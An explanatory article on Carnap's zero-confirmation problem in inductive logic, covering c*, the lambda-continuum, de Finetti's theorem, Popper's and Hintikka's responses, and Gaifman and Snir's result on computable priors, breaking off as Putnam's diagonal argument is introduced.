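# Carnap's zero-confirmation problem: why universal laws get probability zero in inductive logic

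## Carnap, 1945 to 1952: how a universal law gets probability zero

Carnap's zero-confirmation problem is a result in inductive logic, the study of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. It concerns universal laws, which are statements that everything in some domain satisfies a condition, such as "all ravens are black". In the inductive logic that the German-born philosopher Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970) developed in the 1940s, a universal law about infinitely many things has probability zero before anyone has examined any of them, and it still has probability zero after a million favourable cases and no unfavourable ones.

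Scientists speak of well-confirmed laws, yet in *On Inductive Logic* (1945) Carnap derived a probability of zero for universal laws. He conceded that the result "may seem astonishing at first sight" but argued that science can proceed despite it. The result and his defense of it both reappear in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The family of methods he published in 1952 also gives universal laws probability zero, with one exception that hardly anyone would want to use.

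### Probability as a logical relation

Carnap distinguished two concepts of probability. One is the relative frequency of a property in the long run, which only observation can reveal. The other is the degree to which evidence e confirms a hypothesis h, which is a logical relation between the two sentences. The degree is 1 if e entails h and 0 if e contradicts h, and Carnap thought of the values in between as partial entailment. Calculating it requires only the two sentences and a measure, with no further facts about the world. All the probabilities below are of this logical kind.

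The measure supplies a prior, P(h), the probability of h before any evidence. The posterior, the probability of h given e, is then the usual conditional probability:

P(h | e) = P(h and e) / P(e)

A hypothesis with a prior of zero therefore stays at zero whatever the evidence, as long as the evidence itself had positive probability. "h and e" cannot be more probable than h alone, so if P(h) = 0, the numerator is also 0. Evidence can raise the probability of a universal law only if the law's prior is above zero.

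### State descriptions, structure descriptions and c*

Carnap worked with simple artificial languages that have names for individuals and a few basic predicates. The predicates sort individuals into κ mutually exclusive and exhaustive kinds, the Q-predicates. With "raven" and "black" there are four: black ravens, non-black ravens, black things that are not ravens, and things that are neither. "All ravens are black" means that one of these kinds, the non-black ravens, is empty. Other laws of this simple type likewise mean that some number r of the κ kinds are empty, and the larger r is, the stronger the law. With a single predicate F there are two kinds, F and not-F.

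A state description specifies the kind of every individual, so it describes a possible world as completely as the language allows. A structure description specifies only how many individuals there are of each kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives an example with one predicate, F, and four individuals. There are sixteen state descriptions but only five structure descriptions, one for each number of F's from zero to four. The structure "three F's and one not-F" covers four state descriptions, since any of the four individuals could be the not-F. "Two F's and two not-F's" covers six, and "all F" covers one.

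Carnap used an example to reject one obvious way to distribute probability, which is to give every state description the same share. If there are 101 individuals and the first hundred have all turned out to be F, two state descriptions are still possible, one in which the last individual is F and one in which it is not. They have equal weight, so the probability that the last one is F is 1/2, the same as if none of the hundred had been F. Carnap wrote that to adopt this measure is to adopt the principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

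Carnap's own measure meets two requirements. First, it must be symmetrical, meaning that two state descriptions get the same probability if they differ only in which individuals play which part. Carnap wrote in the 1950 book that logic should treat all individuals "on a par". Such a measure is now called exchangeable, because the probability does not depend on the order in which individuals are observed. Second, every structure description must get the same probability, divided equally among its state descriptions. Together these requirements determine a single measure, and Carnap called the resulting degree of confirmation c*.

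In the domain of four, each structure description gets 1/5. The world in which all four individuals are F gets the full 1/5, while each of the four worlds with three F's and one exception gets a quarter of that, 1/20. If the first three individuals are F, the two worlds still possible have weights 1/5 and 1/20, so the fourth individual is F with probability 4/5. Because c* gives uniform worlds more weight than mixed ones, it allows learning from experience, which equal weighting of state descriptions does not.

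Carnap did not regard equal weights for structure descriptions as self-evidently right. He wrote in the 1945 paper that c* could be justified only by its consequences, and in the preface to the 1950 book he disclaimed the idea that c* is "necessarily the best explicatum possible". An explicatum is a precise substitute for a vague everyday concept. If c* is judged by its consequences, the probability it gives universal laws counts as evidence about c*.

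### The numbers with one predicate

With N individuals and one predicate, there are N + 1 structure descriptions. "Everything is F" is one of them, so its prior is 1/(N + 1). Carnap defined the probability of a sentence in an infinite domain as the limit of its probabilities in larger and larger finite domains. Since 1/(N + 1) approaches 0 as N grows, the law has probability 0 in an infinite domain in this simplest case, even though c* makes sensible predictions about single individuals.

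Suppose that someone has observed n individuals and that n_F of them were F. Under c*, the next one is F with probability

(n_F + 1) / (n + 2)

which is the rule of succession that Pierre-Simon Laplace had proposed long before. After 99 F's and no exception, the next individual is F with probability 100/101, about 99 per cent. If it is, the one after that is F with probability 101/102, then 102/103, and so on. To find the probability of an unbroken run, multiply these fractions. Nearly everything cancels, and the probability that the next m individuals are all F is

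100 / (100 + m)

If the first 99 individuals observed are all F, the probability that the next hundred are also F is 1/2, and the probability that the next thousand are is 1/11. In a domain of 999,999 individuals, 999,900 remain after the first 99, so the law that all individuals are F has probability 100/1,000,000, or 1/10,000. In an infinite domain, the law has probability 0.

A longer record raises the probability that any given finite number of further cases will be favourable, but the probability of the universal law stays at zero. After n favourable cases, the probability that the next n will also be favourable is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is close to a half unless n is small. A law about an infinite domain requires the record to stay unbroken through infinitely many such doublings.

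If "everything is F" has probability 0, then "something is not F" has probability 1, even before anyone has observed a thing that is not F. Carnap proved more generally that, in the infinite domain and under the measure behind c*, every sentence that mentions no particular individual has a prior probability of either 0 or 1. Such sentences include almost everything normally called a general hypothesis. Since c* fixes these probabilities at 0 or 1 before any evidence comes in, gathering more evidence would not solve the problem with laws.

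### The λ-continuum, and a proof for all of it

One might suspect that c* is simply the wrong measure. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) Carnap gave up the search for a single one and described a family, the λ-continuum. If an observer has seen n individuals and nᵢ of them were of kind i, then the next individual is of kind i with probability

(nᵢ + λ/κ) / (n + λ)

where κ is again the number of kinds and λ is a number that the user of the method chooses. Setting λ = κ gives (nᵢ + 1)/(n + κ), which is c*.

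*Explication of Inductive Probability* (Maher 2010) shows what λ does by rewriting a slightly more general rule as a weighted average. The observed frequency nᵢ/n gets weight n/(n + λ), and the initial share 1/κ gets weight λ/(n + λ). The rule works as if the observer began with λ imaginary observations spread evenly over the kinds, so when λ is large, it takes many real observations to outweigh them. With one predicate and 99 F's in a row, c* (here λ = 2) gives a probability of 100/101 that the next case is F, while λ = 20 gives 109/119, about 92 per cent. As λ goes to infinity, the rule approaches the measure with no learning.

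Now take any law that excludes r of the κ kinds, and suppose that the first s individuals have all conformed to it. The probability that the next one conforms is the sum of the rule's values for the κ − r permitted kinds. Their counts add up to s, so the sum is

(s + λ(κ − r)/κ) / (s + λ)

It does not matter how the s individuals were distributed among the permitted kinds. The probability that everything conforms is the infinite product of these factors for s = 0, 1, 2, ....

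To see that the product is zero, write each factor as 1 minus the chance of a violation:

1 − (λr/κ) / (s + λ)

Since 1 − x ≤ e⁻ˣ for any number x, the product of the factors is at most e⁻ⱽ, where V is the sum of all the violation chances. V equals λr/κ times the sum of 1/(s + λ) over all s. Like the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., this sum grows without bound, so the product shrinks to zero. The same is true if the product starts at s = 99 or s = 1,000,000, because the sum still grows without bound when its first terms are removed. The prior and posterior are therefore both zero for every law that excludes at least one kind and every λ above 0.

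The value of λ affects how fast the law's posterior falls as the domain grows. In a domain of N individuals, with N much larger than the number n observed so far, the posterior is roughly proportional to (n/N) to the power λr/κ. Under c* the exponent is r, the strength of the law, in agreement with an approximation in Carnap's 1945 paper. Maher reports that Carnap eventually came to favour a λ of 1 or 2. With one predicate and λ = 1, the exponent is only 1/2, and the law about 999,999 individuals has a posterior of about 1/100 after 99 favourable cases, instead of 1/10,000 under c*. In the infinite domain the posterior is zero in both cases. It is also zero under the more general rule, which lets the kinds start with unequal shares. The combined initial share of the excluded kinds then replaces r/κ, and the series still diverges.

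The exception is λ = 0, where the rule reduces to the observed frequency, nᵢ/n. After the first conforming individual, every later factor is s/s = 1, so the product stops shrinking and the law gets a positive probability. But if three individuals have been observed and all were F, the next one is F with probability 1, a consequence that Carnap called "hardly acceptable". The same happens after a single observation. As λ goes to 0, the family approaches a measure that divides all its probability among the κ worlds in which every individual is of the same kind. Laws get a positive probability because every other world gets zero, including any in which a is F and b is not F. Carnap required every state description of a finite domain to have a positive probability, and this measure violates that requirement for any domain of two or more individuals.

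### De Finetti's theorem

The calculation shows that the zero occurs, but not which feature of Carnap's measures is responsible. That feature can be identified using a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved around 1930. According to the theorem, every exchangeable probability over an infinite sequence of individuals, each of them F or not-F, is a mixture of coin-tossing processes. It is as if a number p between 0 and 1 were first drawn from some fixed distribution, and each individual were then independently F with probability p. The long-run relative frequency of F will be p, so the distribution is in effect a prior over limiting frequencies.

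For a given p, the first n individuals are all F with probability pⁿ. The overall probability that they are all F is the average of pⁿ over the distribution of p. As n grows, pⁿ goes to 0 for any p below 1, even 0.999999, but stays at 1 if p is exactly 1. The average therefore approaches the weight at p = 1, so under an exchangeable probability, the probability that everything is F equals the weight that the mixture places on a limiting frequency of 1.

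For c* with one predicate, the mixture is the uniform distribution. The average of pⁿ is then the integral of pⁿ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1), as in the count of structure descriptions. The uniform distribution has weight near p = 1 but none at the point itself. The other members of the λ-continuum with positive, finite λ correspond to beta distributions, with density proportional to (p(1 − p)) raised to the power λ/2 − 1. A large λ concentrates the weight around 1/2 and a small one concentrates it near 0 and 1, but no single point has any weight. At λ = 0 the distribution is no longer smooth, and half the weight is at p = 0 and half at p = 1. The same holds with more than two kinds, except that p becomes a list of κ frequencies, and a law has the weight of the lists in which all the kinds it excludes have frequency 0.

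Evidence cannot raise the law's probability above zero. Observing n F's multiplies the density at each p by pⁿ and rescales the result, which moves the weight closer to p = 1 but never puts positive probability on p = 1 itself. So c* can assign a probability near 1 to the next individual being F while still assigning zero to the law.

The zero therefore comes from Carnap's decision to spread the probability smoothly over frequencies, not from his requirement of symmetry among individuals. A mixture that gives positive probability to a frequency of exactly 1 would also satisfy that requirement, and Jaakko Hintikka later built inductive logics that assign probability in this way. Karl Popper, by contrast, argued that a law's logical probability ought to be zero in any case.

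### Instance confirmation

Carnap replied in 1945 that no one relies on the probability of a law. An engineer asked why a bridge has the supports it has will cite laws of mechanics and call them very reliable. But the engineer is claiming "merely that this bridge will not be a counter-instance", or at most that no bridge engineers build in the next thousand years will be one, rather than betting that there is no exception among billions of instances across all space and time. So Carnap defined the instance confirmation of a law as the probability that the next individual will conform to it. For laws of the form "all swans are white", he also defined a qualified version, the probability that the next swan will be white.

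Neither quantity depends on the size of the domain, and both approach 1 as favourable cases accumulate. They also give a way to choose between two rival laws in an infinite domain, where both laws have probability 0. And they change the standard picture of prediction, because c* gives a probability for the colour of the next swan directly from the observed swans. There is no need to infer a law from past swans first and then deduce the next swan's colour from it. As Carnap put it, "the use of laws is not indispensable for making predictions." Laws keep their place in textbooks as efficient instruments for finding good predictions.

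This reply seems right about what the engineer needs for one bridge, but it is weaker for many bridges. Carnap remarked that "say one hundred" instances could be judged in the same way as one. Under c* with one predicate, however, 99 successes give only an even chance that the next hundred cases contain no failure, and being 99 per cent sure of the next thousand requires about 99,000 successes. The reply works when the predictions are few compared with the observed cases, but confidence in a law usually extends well beyond that.

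Popper raised a sharper objection, that a law refuted by experience can still have a high instance confirmation. He had already used this objection in the 1930s against Hans Reichenbach's theory of induction. If 99 of 100 observed individuals conform to a law and one does not, the law is false, yet under c* with one predicate its instance confirmation is 100/102, about 98 per cent. A law with 49 conforming cases and no exceptions gets the same value (50/51), and one with 20 gets a lower value (21/22). In Popper's own example, a flock of a thousand white swans and one black one leaves "all swans are white" with a score very close to 1 (its qualified instance confirmation under c* is 1001/1003). "All tossed pennies show heads" would settle at about 1/2 instead of 0.

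Carnap had considered such cases. The formulas in the 1945 paper include a term for counter-instances, and Carnap noted that the values still approach 1 if the number of counter-instances stays small and fixed. This is correct for betting, since 98 per cent is a reasonable probability that the next beam will hold if 99 out of 100 have held. Carnap also recommended the law with the higher instance confirmation only "if no reasons of another nature are against it", and a refutation is surely such a reason. But then deductive logic rules out the refuted law, and the degree of confirmation plays no part.

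Popper also observed that the new quantity is not a probability of the law, and that the qualified version depends on how the law is worded. "All swans are white" and "all non-white things are non-swans" are logically equivalent. Yet after a thousand white swans and no other observations, the next swan is white with probability 1001/1002, while the next non-white thing is a non-swan with probability 1/2. Popper suggested a repair for this defect, but the main objection does not depend on the defect. Instance confirmation is a good measure of how far to trust the next prediction, but it fails as a measure of how well a law has stood up to the evidence, because it can rank a law known to be false above one with no observed exceptions.

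## Popper and Hintikka, 1959 to 1976: whether the zero is unavoidable

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper agreed with Carnap that universal laws have probability zero, but denied that Carnap's choice of measure had anything to do with it. In a new appendix, he argued that any law about an infinite universe must have logical probability zero, before and after any finite amount of evidence. If so, looking for a better measure than c* is pointless. But in 1966 Jaakko Hintikka published a family of measures under which laws start with a probability above zero and approach 1 as favourable cases accumulate, so at least one of Popper's premises must be optional.

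### Popper's proof from independent instances

Popper's main argument has three premises. First, "everything is F" amounts to an infinite conjunction, "the first individual is F, and the second is F, and so on", and its probability is the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer finite parts. Second, every instance has the same probability q, which is below 1. Third, the instances are independent, so learning that one individual is F doesn't change the probability that any other is. The probability that the first n individuals are all F is then qⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows, so the law has probability 0. With q = 1/2, the probability is below one in a million after twenty instances. Popper excluded q = 1 because "all swans are white" and "all swans are black" would then both be certain, and we could conclude by logic alone that there are no swans.

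Carnap accepted the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in his infinite language, a universal sentence corresponds to the conjunction of all its instances. But the argument hardly depends on this premise, because even someone who rejects the limit must admit that the law entails every finite conjunction of its instances and so cannot be more probable than any of them.

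The zero result depends on the second premise. If the instances are independent and have probabilities 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on (1 − 1/k² for k = 2, 3, 4, ...), the probability that they all hold is 1/2. But anyone who adopts these numbers must be surer of the thousandth individual than of the first before seeing either. Carnap's symmetry requirement forbids this difference in confidence, and few people would want to defend it.

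Popper considered the remaining premise, independence, the only neutral assumption, because any dependence between instances would posit "something like a causal connection", which logic cannot supply. But independence rules out learning from experience in Carnap's sense. If q = 1/2, the probability that the next individual is F is still 1/2 after a million F's in a row. Popper accepted this and held that we learn by testing laws instead.

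Langtry (1977), in *Popper on Induction and Independence*, tried to refute the independence premise. "k is not F" is equivalent to the universal sentence "for every x, if x is k, then x is not F". Langtry applied Popper's reasoning to that sentence, got zero for it too, and derived a contradiction. But the contradiction arises even without independence. Only one individual can be k, so at most one instance of the universal sentence can be false. Langtry also assumed that all the instances are equally probable, and infinitely many mutually exclusive failures can be equally probable only if each has probability zero. Together with the limit premise, this makes "k is not F" certain, which conflicts with Langtry's other premises. So the proof does not show that independence is the premise to give up.

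De Finetti's theorem provides a better reason to give up independence. It represents every exchangeable probability as a mixture of long-run frequencies. One F makes another F more probable unless the mixture has all its weight at a single frequency (Langtry credits J. Humburg with a related result). Independence is that exception. Someone who adopts it with q = 1/2 is certain, before observing anything, that the long-run frequency of F is exactly 1/2. This is a much stronger factual commitment than the mild dependence that Popper objected to.

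Popper also gave an argument that doesn't assume independence. It treats all proportions of F's among n individuals as equally probable, which is c* with one predicate. So it shows that this particular distribution puts no weight on a frequency of 1, but not whether another distribution could.

Colin Howson reached a similar conclusion in a 1973 paper, *Must the Logical Probability of Laws Be Zero?*. Peter Urbach, a co-author of Howson's, wrote in an obituary for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, that Howson's argument "removed an essential plank" from Popper's philosophy. Contessa (2006), in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, also challenged the general validity of two of the three assumptions behind what Contessa took to be Popper's main argument.

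### Infinitely many rival laws

Popper's other argument starts from an observation by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys. Infinitely many mutually incompatible laws can explain any body of data, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. So the laws cannot all have the same positive probability, but they can have unequal ones, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed giving higher probabilities to simpler laws, meaning those with fewer adjustable parameters.

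Popper accepted the arithmetic but argued that every such assignment of positive priors violates the theorem that a law with fewer parameters can never be more probable than a law with more. Only finitely many laws can share the highest prior, so some law has more parameters than any of them. Its prior is lower than theirs, which contradicts the theorem. Popper concluded that all the priors must be zero.

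The supposed theorem is the weak point. "All planets move in circles" cannot be more probable than "all planets move in ellipses", because a circle is a kind of ellipse and the first law therefore entails the second. But the axioms of probability allow circles to have probability 1/2 and non-circular ellipses 1/4, which gives ellipses in the broad sense 3/4. Popper ranked non-circular ellipses above circles by dividing the possible orbits into a fine grid and counting them, which works only if every possibility on the grid has equal weight. This is the same kind of assumption that produced independence.

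Popper also attacked Jeffreys's result that if a law has positive probability and its predictions keep coming true, the probability of its next prediction must approach 1. He objected that any run of penny tosses fits one law that predicts heads next and another that predicts tails, so both outcomes would end up with a probability near 1. But the rival that first departs from a given law at the next toss is a different law each time, and the later rivals can have smaller priors. For example, if "always heads" has a prior of 1/2 and each law "heads before toss n, tails from then on" has a prior of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, then after nine heads "always heads" has probability 512/513, and tails on the tenth toss has probability 1/1026.

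### What Popper wanted from the zero

Popper welcomed the zero. A law with more content excludes more possibilities, so it is easier to test and also less probable. Popper argued that since scientists prefer informative laws, they cannot be aiming at high probability. A law that survives severe tests gains a degree of corroboration, which can rise while its probability stays at zero. For a statistical hypothesis that puts a probability at 1 and has passed n severe tests, Popper calculated a corroboration of n/(n + 2). This is close to (n + 1)/(n + 2), the probability that Laplace's rule gives for the next success. Popper suggested that this resemblance, together with a failure to distinguish probability from corroboration, might explain why people had found Laplace's result intuitively satisfactory.

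The zero also caused trouble for Popper, who had measured a statement's content as 1 minus its probability. Every universal law therefore had content 1, the same as a contradiction. He responded with a "fine structure" of content, under which one law has more content than another if it is less probable in every sufficiently large finite universe. Langtry called this "quite bankrupt". That seems too harsh, since the finite comparisons are well defined once someone has chosen a measure, although anything arbitrary in that choice also affects the comparisons.

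*In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (Rowbottom 2006) replied to Contessa with a more modest version of Popper's argument. On this reading, Popper was arguing against identifying logical probability with degree of confirmation, rather than against Bayesianism, and the argument does not need an infinite universe. It requires only that some laws have probability zero on any finite evidence, and Rowbottom offered an example from Newtonian mechanics. One well-tested law with probability zero would show that corroboration is not probability, but not that "all ravens are black" must have probability zero.

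### Hintikka's constituents

Carnap's rules give the probability that the next individual is of a given kind, and the probability of a law follows from them. Hintikka instead assigned priors directly to general statements called constituents. A constituent says exactly which of the κ kinds have instances and which have none. With one predicate, F, there are three constituents: everything is F, nothing is F, and some things are F while others are not. With "raven" and "black" there are four kinds and fifteen constituents, since at least one kind must have an instance. Exactly one constituent is true, and a law holds in only some of them. "All ravens are black" holds in the seven that have no non-black ravens. A constituent's width, w, is the number of kinds that have instances.

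The priors depend on a new parameter, α. Saz and Fekri (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making*, who apply inductive logic to the problem of which observations automated vehicles should transmit, explain them by means of an imagined sample. Suppose that α individuals turn up one after another and follow Carnap's rule. A constituent's prior is proportional to the probability that all of them belong to its w kinds:

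(wλ/κ)/λ × (1 + wλ/κ)/(1 + λ) × ... × (α − 1 + wλ/κ)/(α − 1 + λ)

The denominators are the same for every constituent, so only the numerators affect the comparison. When α is not a whole number, the prior is proportional to Γ(α + wλ/κ)/Γ(wλ/κ), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

If α = 0, the imagined sample is empty and all constituents are equally probable. If α is large, the sample would almost certainly include every kind, so the widest constituent gets nearly all the probability. As α goes to infinity, that constituent's probability goes to 1, and the result is Carnap's λ-continuum, including its zero probabilities for universal laws.

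Within a constituent of width w, Hintikka used a rule like Carnap's, with w in place of κ. The next individual is of a permitted kind i with probability

(nᵢ + λ/w) / (n + λ)

and excluded kinds have probability 0. Bayes's theorem then combines the priors with the probability that each constituent gives to the evidence.

### The case of one predicate

Let λ = κ = 2. The priors of "all F", "none F" and "mixed" are then in the ratio 1 : 1 : α + 1. Suppose that the first n individuals are all F, with n at least 1. The first F eliminates "none F". Under "all F" the evidence had probability 1, and under "mixed" it had probability 1/(n + 1), as with c*. The weights of the two surviving constituents are therefore 1 and (α + 1)/(n + 1), so that

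P(all F | n F's) = (n + 1) / (n + α + 2)

| Posterior of "all F" | n = 1 | n = 9 | n = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2/3 | 10/11 | 100/101 |
| α = 5 | 2/8 | 10/16 | 100/106 |
| α = 100 | 2/103 | 10/111 | 100/201 |
| Carnap's c* (α → ∞) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single not-F reduces the law's probability to 0. A refuted law therefore cannot outrank an unrefuted one, as it can with instance confirmation.

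In de Finetti's terms, Hintikka gave positive probability to the long-run frequencies 0 and 1, to which Carnap's smooth mixtures gave none. Each gets a share of 1/(α + 3), and c*'s uniform distribution gets the rest. The measure is still exchangeable, so Popper could not object that it treats individuals unequally. Jeffreys had used a similar prior, with half the weight at a frequency of 1 and half spread uniformly. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives from it a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) for the law after n successes. This is Hintikka's value for α = 0, since the two priors lead to the same distribution after the first F. It is also the value Laplace gave for the probability that the next trial succeeds.

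Predictions also change. After nine F's, c* gives a probability of 10/11 that the next individual is F. With α = 0 the probability is 120/121, because the law has probability 10/11 and, if true, guarantees an F.

### Choosing α

In the one-predicate case, α is the number of favourable cases, with no exceptions, needed to make the law exactly as probable as not. Someone who sets α = 5 reaches even odds after five F's, while someone who sets α = 1,000,000 needs a million. Logic does not determine which choice is right, just as it did not determine the value of Carnap's λ.

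Low values of α have strange consequences. Take the language with "raven" and "black", let α = 0, and let λ = w, a convenient special case in which the rule within each constituent is (nᵢ + 1)/(n + w). If the first nine individuals are all black ravens, "all ravens are black" has a posterior of about 90 per cent, which may seem acceptable, but "everything in the universe is a black raven" has a posterior of about 74 per cent. With α = 5 (and λ = 4 in the formula for the priors), the second figure falls to about 24 per cent. A user would presumably choose α to avoid such results, as Carnap chose c* for its consequences, but then α reflects an opinion about how uniform the world is.

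Hintikka and Ilkka Niiniluoto tried to derive such systems from principles about prediction in *An Axiomatic Foundation for the Logic of Inductive Generalization* (1976). In Carnap's continuum, the probability that the next individual is of a given kind depends only on how many individuals have been observed and how many of them were of that kind. Hintikka and Niiniluoto kept exchangeability but let the probability also depend on how many different kinds have been observed. Suppose four of nine observed individuals were black ravens. Under c*, the probability that the next is a black raven is 5/13, about 38 per cent, however varied the other five were. Under the α = 0 system just described, it is also 5/13 if all four kinds have appeared, but about 44 per cent if only two have, because the evidence then makes constituents with fewer kinds more probable.

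Among the systems that satisfy the 1976 axioms, Carnap's continuum is the only one in which every law that excludes a kind has probability zero. So the zero depends on the assumption that the variety of the evidence is irrelevant to prediction, and it is hard to see why logic should require that. However, the axioms do not settle how much variety should count, and with more than two kinds they leave more parameters free than Hintikka's two. Theo Kuipers's *A Two-Dimensional Continuum of a Priori Probability Distributions on Constituents* (1976) added a second parameter to the priors alone.

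### Holm: revising the method instead

Ruurik Holm's *Constructive Perspectives on Inductive Logic* (2009) addressed the difficulty of justifying any fixed method in the λ-continuum by introducing a "correction rule" that adjusts the method as observations come in. Holm's *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations* (2013) showed that, under this rule, an infinite stream of uniform evidence has a positive limiting probability. Because Carnap defined probability in an infinite domain as a limit over finite ones, the corresponding law also has a positive probability, both before and after evidence.

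A made-up schedule for λ shows how this can work. Under a fixed λ, the chances of a first exception shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite. Suppose instead that, with one predicate, λ is 1 after one observation, 4/7 after two, and in general 2s/((s + 1)² − 2) after s. In an unbroken run of F's, the chance that the next individual is the first exception is then 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first individual is F with probability 1/2, and the later probabilities of F (3/4, 8/9, 15/16, ...) multiply to 1/2, so the law has a prior of 1/4.

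This schedule violates symmetry, since it gives the sequence F, F, not-F a probability of 1/24 and the sequence F, not-F, F a probability of 1/16, although they differ only in order. De Finetti's theorem implies that any rule for revising λ that gives the law a positive probability must either assign positive prior probability to a frequency of 1, as Hintikka's system does, or make the order of observations matter. Revising λ may be a more natural way to arrive at a positive probability than stipulating α, but it still requires a prior commitment.

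### Dependence on the language

Hintikka's priors also depend on which predicates the language contains, even when the law and what we know about F's stay the same. With F alone and α = 0, "everything is F" has a prior of 1/3. Adding an unrelated predicate G gives fifteen constituents, three of which make everything F, so the prior falls to 1/5. A third predicate lowers it to 1/17, and a fourth to 1/257.

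Popper also objected more generally to the idea that past instances raise the probability of future ones on purely logical grounds. If all the things observed so far are red, one can construct another predicate that is true of all of them, but true of the next thing only if it is not red. Popper thought that favouring "red" meant believing "in the magic of human language". The objection applies equally to Carnap and Hintikka. It does not return laws to zero probability, because laws using either predicate can have positive probability. But someone must still decide which predicates count as basic, and the formulas for α and λ do not settle that.

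The system described so far also covers only finitely many one-place predicates, such as "is a raven". Many scientific laws concern relations, such as "is heavier than" or "attracts". Saz and Fekri describe an extension by Risto Hilpinen to two-place predicates, in which an individual's kind depends on its relations to others. The number of possibilities then grows very quickly. A single two-place predicate allows four patterns between two individuals, up to 16 kinds of individual, and up to 65,536 constituents. Two such predicates allow up to 65,536 kinds and up to 2 to the power 65,536 constituents.

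Saz and Fekri therefore use a much simpler method for their vehicles, which gives all constituents the same prior and eliminates only those incompatible with the evidence. This keeps the probability of laws above zero but loses most of the learning that Hintikka wanted. In the one-predicate case, the first F eliminates "none F" and leaves "all F" and "mixed" with 1/2 each. A million more F's would be compatible with both, so the law "all F" would stay at 1/2.

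## Gaifman and Snir, 1982: every computable prior gives some law zero

Carnap's and Hintikka's languages can express the law that all ravens are black, but not the law that every second toss of a coin lands heads. Stating a law about order requires numbers, and Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, studied priors over languages that include them. Such a prior can give "all ravens are black" a positive probability, but every prior that an algorithm can calculate gives some other law probability zero. This zero comes from the limits of computation, whereas Carnap's came from the way he spread probability over frequencies.

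### Adding arithmetic to the language

The new language contains ordinary arithmetic, with names for the natural numbers, symbols for addition and multiplication, and quantifiers over numbers. Arithmetic is the same in every possible world, but the language also has a few empirical symbols whose interpretation differs between worlds. For example, "n is F" could mean that the nth toss lands heads or that the nth object on some list is red. If F is the only empirical symbol, a world is an infinite sequence of F's and not-F's.

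Arithmetic can describe how any algorithm works, so the language contains every law of the form "n is F exactly when this algorithm outputs yes for n". These are the computable laws, such as "everything is F", "exactly the even numbers are F" and "exactly the primes are F". Each is true in only one world.

No exchangeable prior gives the even-number law a positive probability. Swapping one F with one not-F in the even-number sequence produces a different sequence, and infinitely many sequences can be made this way. An exchangeable prior must give them all the same probability as the original, and since they are mutually exclusive, that probability must be zero. The same argument applies to every computable law except "everything is F" and "nothing is F". Hintikka's system is exchangeable, so it gives these laws probability zero too. Gaifman and Snir called Carnap's symmetry requirement "extremely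 restrictive" and did without it.

### The Gaifman condition

A prior must still obey the usual rules. It gives probability 1 to any sentence that is true in every world, which includes all the truths of arithmetic, and it adds the probabilities of incompatible sentences. A further rule, which the logician Haim Gaifman had introduced in 1964, covers the quantifiers:

P(for all x, φ(x)) = the limit of P(φ(0) and φ(1) and ... and φ(n)) as n grows

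For "there is an x such that φ(x)", the rule uses "or" instead of "and". Carnap and Popper had used this limit for simple laws, but it now also applies to sentences with several quantifiers. Take "there are infinitely many F's", which means that for every x there is a larger y that is F, and let F be heads on a fair coin. For a given x, the probability of at least one head in the next m tosses is 1 − 1/2ᵐ, which goes to 1 as m grows. Every instance of the sentence therefore has probability 1, and so does every finite conjunction of instances. By the rule, the whole sentence then has probability 1.

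Working outwards in this way, one can derive the probability of any sentence from the probabilities of quantifier-free sentences. So two priors that agree on all quantifier-free sentences agree on every sentence.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, claim that the Gaifman condition follows from the other rules once every world has the natural numbers as its domain. This seems to be a mistake. In a lottery where exactly one number is F and each particular number has probability 0 of being F, "something is F" has probability 1, but "one of the numbers from 0 to n is F" has probability 0 for every n. The other rules allow this because they only cover sums of finitely many probabilities. The Gaifman condition forbids it, so the condition is an additional assumption, though a natural one.

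It also allows a workable definition, under which a prior is computable if an algorithm can calculate its values on quantifier-free sentences to any desired accuracy. The definition can't require this for all sentences, because such an algorithm would distinguish the true sentences of arithmetic, which have probability 1, from the false ones, which have probability 0. Alfred Tarski had proved that no formula of arithmetic can define that distinction, so no algorithm can compute it. Mercier and colleagues object that the definition ignores exactly the sentences that arithmetic was wanted for. Their objection matters to anyone who hopes to calculate the probability of a complicated law, but it doesn't weaken the negative result below, since any prior that meets a stricter definition also meets this one.

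### Dogmatic priors

Gaifman and Snir regarded a prior as dogmatic if it gives probability zero to a consistent sentence, meaning one that is true in at least one world. No evidence of positive probability can raise that sentence's probability above zero.

Gaifman and Snir's Theorem 2.1 can make dogmatism look harmless. Suppose someone observes the individuals 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn. Then with probability 1, the posterior of each sentence in the language tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. The theorem also shows that if two people's priors give probability zero to the same sets of worlds, then with probability 1 the largest difference between their posteriors, over all sentences, shrinks to zero.

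However, "with probability 1" here means probability under the prior itself, so convergence can fail in any set of worlds to which the prior gives probability zero. These can include worlds where a law with a prior of zero is true. For example, c* gives probability 0 to the world where everything is F, and in that world its posterior for "everything is F" stays at 0 forever. Gaifman and Snir therefore called their theorem an "inner justification". It doesn't justify the choice of prior or give an estimate of how long convergence takes.

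No such exception arises for a computable law with a positive prior q. After n conforming cases, its posterior is q divided by the probability that the first n cases conform. By the Gaifman condition, that probability falls towards q as n grows, so the posterior rises towards 1 if the law is true. An observer can therefore come to believe a true computable law if and only if its prior is positive.

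### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable prior can give every computable law a positive probability. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had already found the main reason for this in a critique of Carnap published in 1963. In *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Sterkenburg (2018) explains that Putnam took Carnap to be designing a "universal learning machine" and argued that no such machine is possible.

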